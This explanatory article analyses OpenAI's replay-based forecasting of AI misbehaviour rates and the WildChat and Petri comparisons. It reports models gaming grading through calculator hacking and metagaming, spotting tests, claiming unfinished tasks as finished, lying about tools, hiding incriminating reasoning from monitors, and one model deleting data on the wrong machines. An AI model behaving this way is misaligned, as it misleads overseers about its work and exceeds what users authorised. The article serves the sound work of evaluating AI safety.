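Across all 60 forecasts for the three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, such as forecasting 15 cases when the true number was 10.

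These figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the rates listed in the paper give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both methods. On the team's preregistered statistical test, Deployment Simulation did no better overall than assuming the rates would not change.

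The replay forecast was closer to the actual failure rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need a forecast for the categories that will change, but nobody knows before release which ones those are. A predicted jump could be a real change or a fault in the replay.

To find out where the errors came from, the team had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Since the users were the same, any difference between the replayed and real failure rates had to come from the replay or from chance. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate replies, which OpenAI has since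 changed.

### Whether models recognise a replay

Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness. They showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from real conversations. OpenAI gives a figure of 5.1% for replayed conversations.

The standard tests contained obvious signs that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or instructions to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. These errors don't necessarily make a forecast less accurate, because a model that misclassifies a real conversation as a test will probably also misclassify the replay and behave the same way in both.

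The team also looked for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of transcripts from two groups of behaviour tests, and in 0.12% of real conversations. For this and the other measures of awareness, the rates in replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* uses "standard tests" for both the 54% result and the 98.9–100% recognition rates, but these come from different tests. The recognition rates come from a group that includes SWE-bench, the AIME mathematics exam and staged tests of scheming, but not Challenging Prompts, which are real users' messages. They therefore can't explain why Challenging Prompts predicted changes badly.

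This experiment lacked one possible clue that a conversation is a test, which is earlier replies written by a different model. GPT-5.2 replayed conversations from its own deployment, so the earlier replies were in its own style. A new model replays an older model's conversations, and it may have reason to suspect a test if it can tell that it didn't write the earlier replies.

### How many conversations a rare failure needs

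A replay can measure a failure only if the failure appears in the sample. If it occurs in a share *p* of conversations, and the evaluator replays *n* independent ones, then:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 0.003% of conversations, its probability *p* in each conversation is 0.00003. The chance of seeing no failures in 100,000 conversations is 0.99997^100,000, or about 5%, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 95%. In general, a 95% chance of seeing a failure takes about 3/*p* conversations, as in Kaur's calculations for harmful prompts.

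| True rate | Average number of cases in 100,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 3 in 100,000 (0.003%) | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Seeing a failure once is much easier than measuring its rate. If the true rate is 0.003%, a sample of 100,000 will contain between one and six failures about 92% of the time, so the forecast could easily be as low as a third of the true rate or as high as double.

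False alarms could also outnumber so few real cases. A grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies would produce ten false alarms in the same sample.

Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour takes a larger sample still, because an audit may miss a single odd reply. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in just under 0.003% of conversations would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, which is good evidence against a common new failure if the audit is as sensitive as the team assumed.

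The evidence for that sensitivity is one successful retrospective test, in which the audit found calculator hacking in a replay of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. OpenAI could have caught the behaviour before release by running the audit then. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when it ran the test.

Replaying past conversations can easily miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. In a service that handled a billion conversations a year (an invented figure), it would happen about 100 times a year. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then reweighting the results. This could work when evaluators know where to look, but it wouldn't help if a failure depended on a new ability that nobody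 had tried to use in the old conversations.

### Whose conversations the sample leaves out

The sample included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, requests from software that connects directly to the models, and any conversation with an attached file. OpenAI also left these out when it measured the real rates, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the forecasts would be for the excluded conversations. Someone with a harmful purpose might well choose a temporary chat or refuse to share data.

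Past users are also an imperfect guide to future ones. People may bring harder or riskier requests to a stronger model, and a new tool may give them new reasons to use it. The models in the study were closely related and released within about seven months of each other. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would hold after a sudden change in what models can do.

The way people use a model can change even when the model doesn't. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this. The team concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have been a better starting point than the longer periods it used.

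A replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. Simulating several replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. The method does test replies late in long conversations, where Anthropic found that models can go wrong. But the older model wrote all the earlier replies, so a replay could miss a new model's tendency to lead a conversation in a bad direction over several exchanges.

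### Replaying the work of agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since. An unreleased model with access to live systems might also delete data or leak secrets during the test. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the response to each action, as Petri's auditor does.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents. The simulated responses were unconvincing at first. A judge model shown a real and a simulated continuation of a task picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge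 could not tell the two apart.

That result applies to one judge, which the team had repeatedly strengthened while improving the simulator. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time. The record of the original task is also less useful when the new model takes a very different route from the old one, as an agent does when it finds a new way around a restriction. The simulation may therefore be least realistic in the cases where evaluators most need realism.

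OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation-based forecast of agent behavior with real work. The simulation predicted that Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of Sol's use inside the company showed increases of similar size. In one case, Sol couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it deleted data on three others.

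This is encouraging evidence that replays can detect a change in agents' behaviour. But some of the replayed tasks came from work with an earlier version of Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on use of an older model. OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from that of outside customers, so the rates may not apply to customers.

### Use in release decisions

OpenAI now uses the forecasts in describing a new model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that many of OpenAI's observations about Sol's misbehaviour came from Deployment Simulation.

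OpenAI replayed the same kind of conversations with its new model, Sol, and with GPT-5.5, then compared the two replays. A fault in the simulation cancels out if it affects both models equally. The comparison predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a drop of roughly 40% in bad responses about mental health. OpenAI judged that the rise didn't materially change the model's risk.

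A developer using only Challenging Prompts would have seen Sol's unsafe replies on sexual content fall slightly, from 5.6% to 5.2%, whereas the replay predicted a rise. The replay's prediction could be a false alarm, because OpenAI used a lenient statistical test that would flag about one in ten categories even if nothing had changed. Only the rate of unsafe replies after release could show which was right.

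That last step has already proved hard to keep up. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. Such changes may improve the next forecast, but they leave the previous one unchecked. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping a copy of the old grading procedure until it has measured the real rates.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by replaying more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The monitor had relied on that reasoning in the tests of Sol. If it did so again for Astra, some of the drop in flags could be due to the monitor having less evidence rather than to better behaviour. For example, a monitor that caught 80%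 of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's would report half as many cases for Astra even if the two models misbehaved equally often.

### OpenAI as forecaster and grader

OpenAI chose the categories, trained the model that graded the replies, and owns the conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the main comparison without its private data. The public registration makes it harder to adjust forecasts later, and the team reported results unfavourable to its method. The team also corrected two mistakes that had made the method look better than it was. After those corrections, the method's advantage over Challenging Prompts in predicting GPT-5.4's exact rates was barely statistically significant, and Williams and colleagues no longer treat it as a confirmed prediction.

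Good forecasts also don't prove that the grader is right, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the "real" rate. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 reply per 100,000 in the replay and 10 per 100,000 after release, and the grader wrongly flags another 20 per 100,000 each time. The measured rates would be 21 and 30, so the forecast would seem off by a factor of 1.4 when it was really off by a factor of 10. OpenAI checked its graders before using them, but acknowledges that their labels may be less precise for rare behaviours.

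### The test with public conversations

Outside evaluators could get around the privacy problem by replaying public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* with WildChat, which Yu and colleagues used to estimate how often people make harmful requests. WildChat contains a million real conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published.

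Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer models, from o3 to GPT-5.4. For each model, they compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the replays with the rates in ChatGPT. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would usually mean a real rate between about 1 and 110 per 100,000.

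Williams and colleagues used WildChat conversations to predict how often models would misbehave. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, which is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not to detect a doubling. The forecasts were less useful for comparing models. Predictions of which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations were more accurate, with an average error of a factor of 1.75.

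Old conversations can reveal faults that first appear in a newer model. Calculator hacking was new with GPT-5.1, yet the model did it about as often on the old conversations in WildChat as it had in ChatGPT. A conversation only has to give the model an opportunity for the behaviour, such as a sum to work out.

In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider closest to the work of agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for much of that ratio, since 95% of all the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. WildChat is of little use for predicting these categories, since about 67% of the conversations in the sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were just a greeting. The real rates came from ChatGPT,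 so the study doesn't show how well WildChat would predict a coding agent's failure rates.

OpenAI's grader reads a model's private reasoning when it looks for dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't see that reasoning. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, however, because a confident answer doesn't show the doubts in the reasoning behind it.

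Developers could tune their models to WildChat, as with any public suite, if regulators began to rely on it. OpenAI had no such incentive in this study, so the results may be better than a regulator would get later. A newer public collection would help with both this problem and the shortage of agent tasks, as long as someone with private data also checked the predictions made from it.

### Why WildChat and Petri rank models alike

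Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. They had each model reply to 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies containing anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared on a chart of results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging scenarios. These 11 models ranked in almost the same order in both sets of results, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

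This is surprising because the two tests use different material. Petri is designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or undermining human oversight, while most WildChat users want ordinary help. CheatBench and Gray Swan's test both measure cheating by agents, yet they ranked Gemini and Grok in opposite order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. The first is that each model has a general tendency to behave well or badly, in everyday conversations and extreme situations alike. If so, outsiders could learn something about the risk of serious misbehaviour from a cheap test on public data.

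The second, which they call more cautious, is that common faults dominate Petri's overall score. A model that makes things up or agrees too readily to requests will lose points in many scenarios, while attempts to escape oversight are rare. Suppose model A shows ordinary faults in 10% of scenarios and serious misbehaviour in 0.5%, while the rates for model B are 20% and 0.1%. Adding the two rates makes model A look much safer, although its serious misbehaviour is five times as common. A ranking based on WildChat conversations would probably also put model A first, but the match between the two rankings would not be evidence about serious misbehaviour.

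Scores from WildChat and Petri followed similar trends over time, so release dates could produce some of the agreement under either explanation. The same can happen between capability benchmarks.

The judge may also have favoured its own developer's models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the WildChat ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order. But o3 is an OpenAI model too, so it could have the same bias. The agreement with Petri is better evidence against favouritism, because Anthropic ran those tests. However, Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names on the chart from the models' release dates.

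They don't know which explanation is correct. One way to find out would be to compare the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for serious misbehaviour alone, using models released within a few months of each other. Close agreement would support the first explanation. The comparison would need many more Petri runs than an overall ranking does, because serious misbehaviour is rare even in scenarios designed to provoke it.
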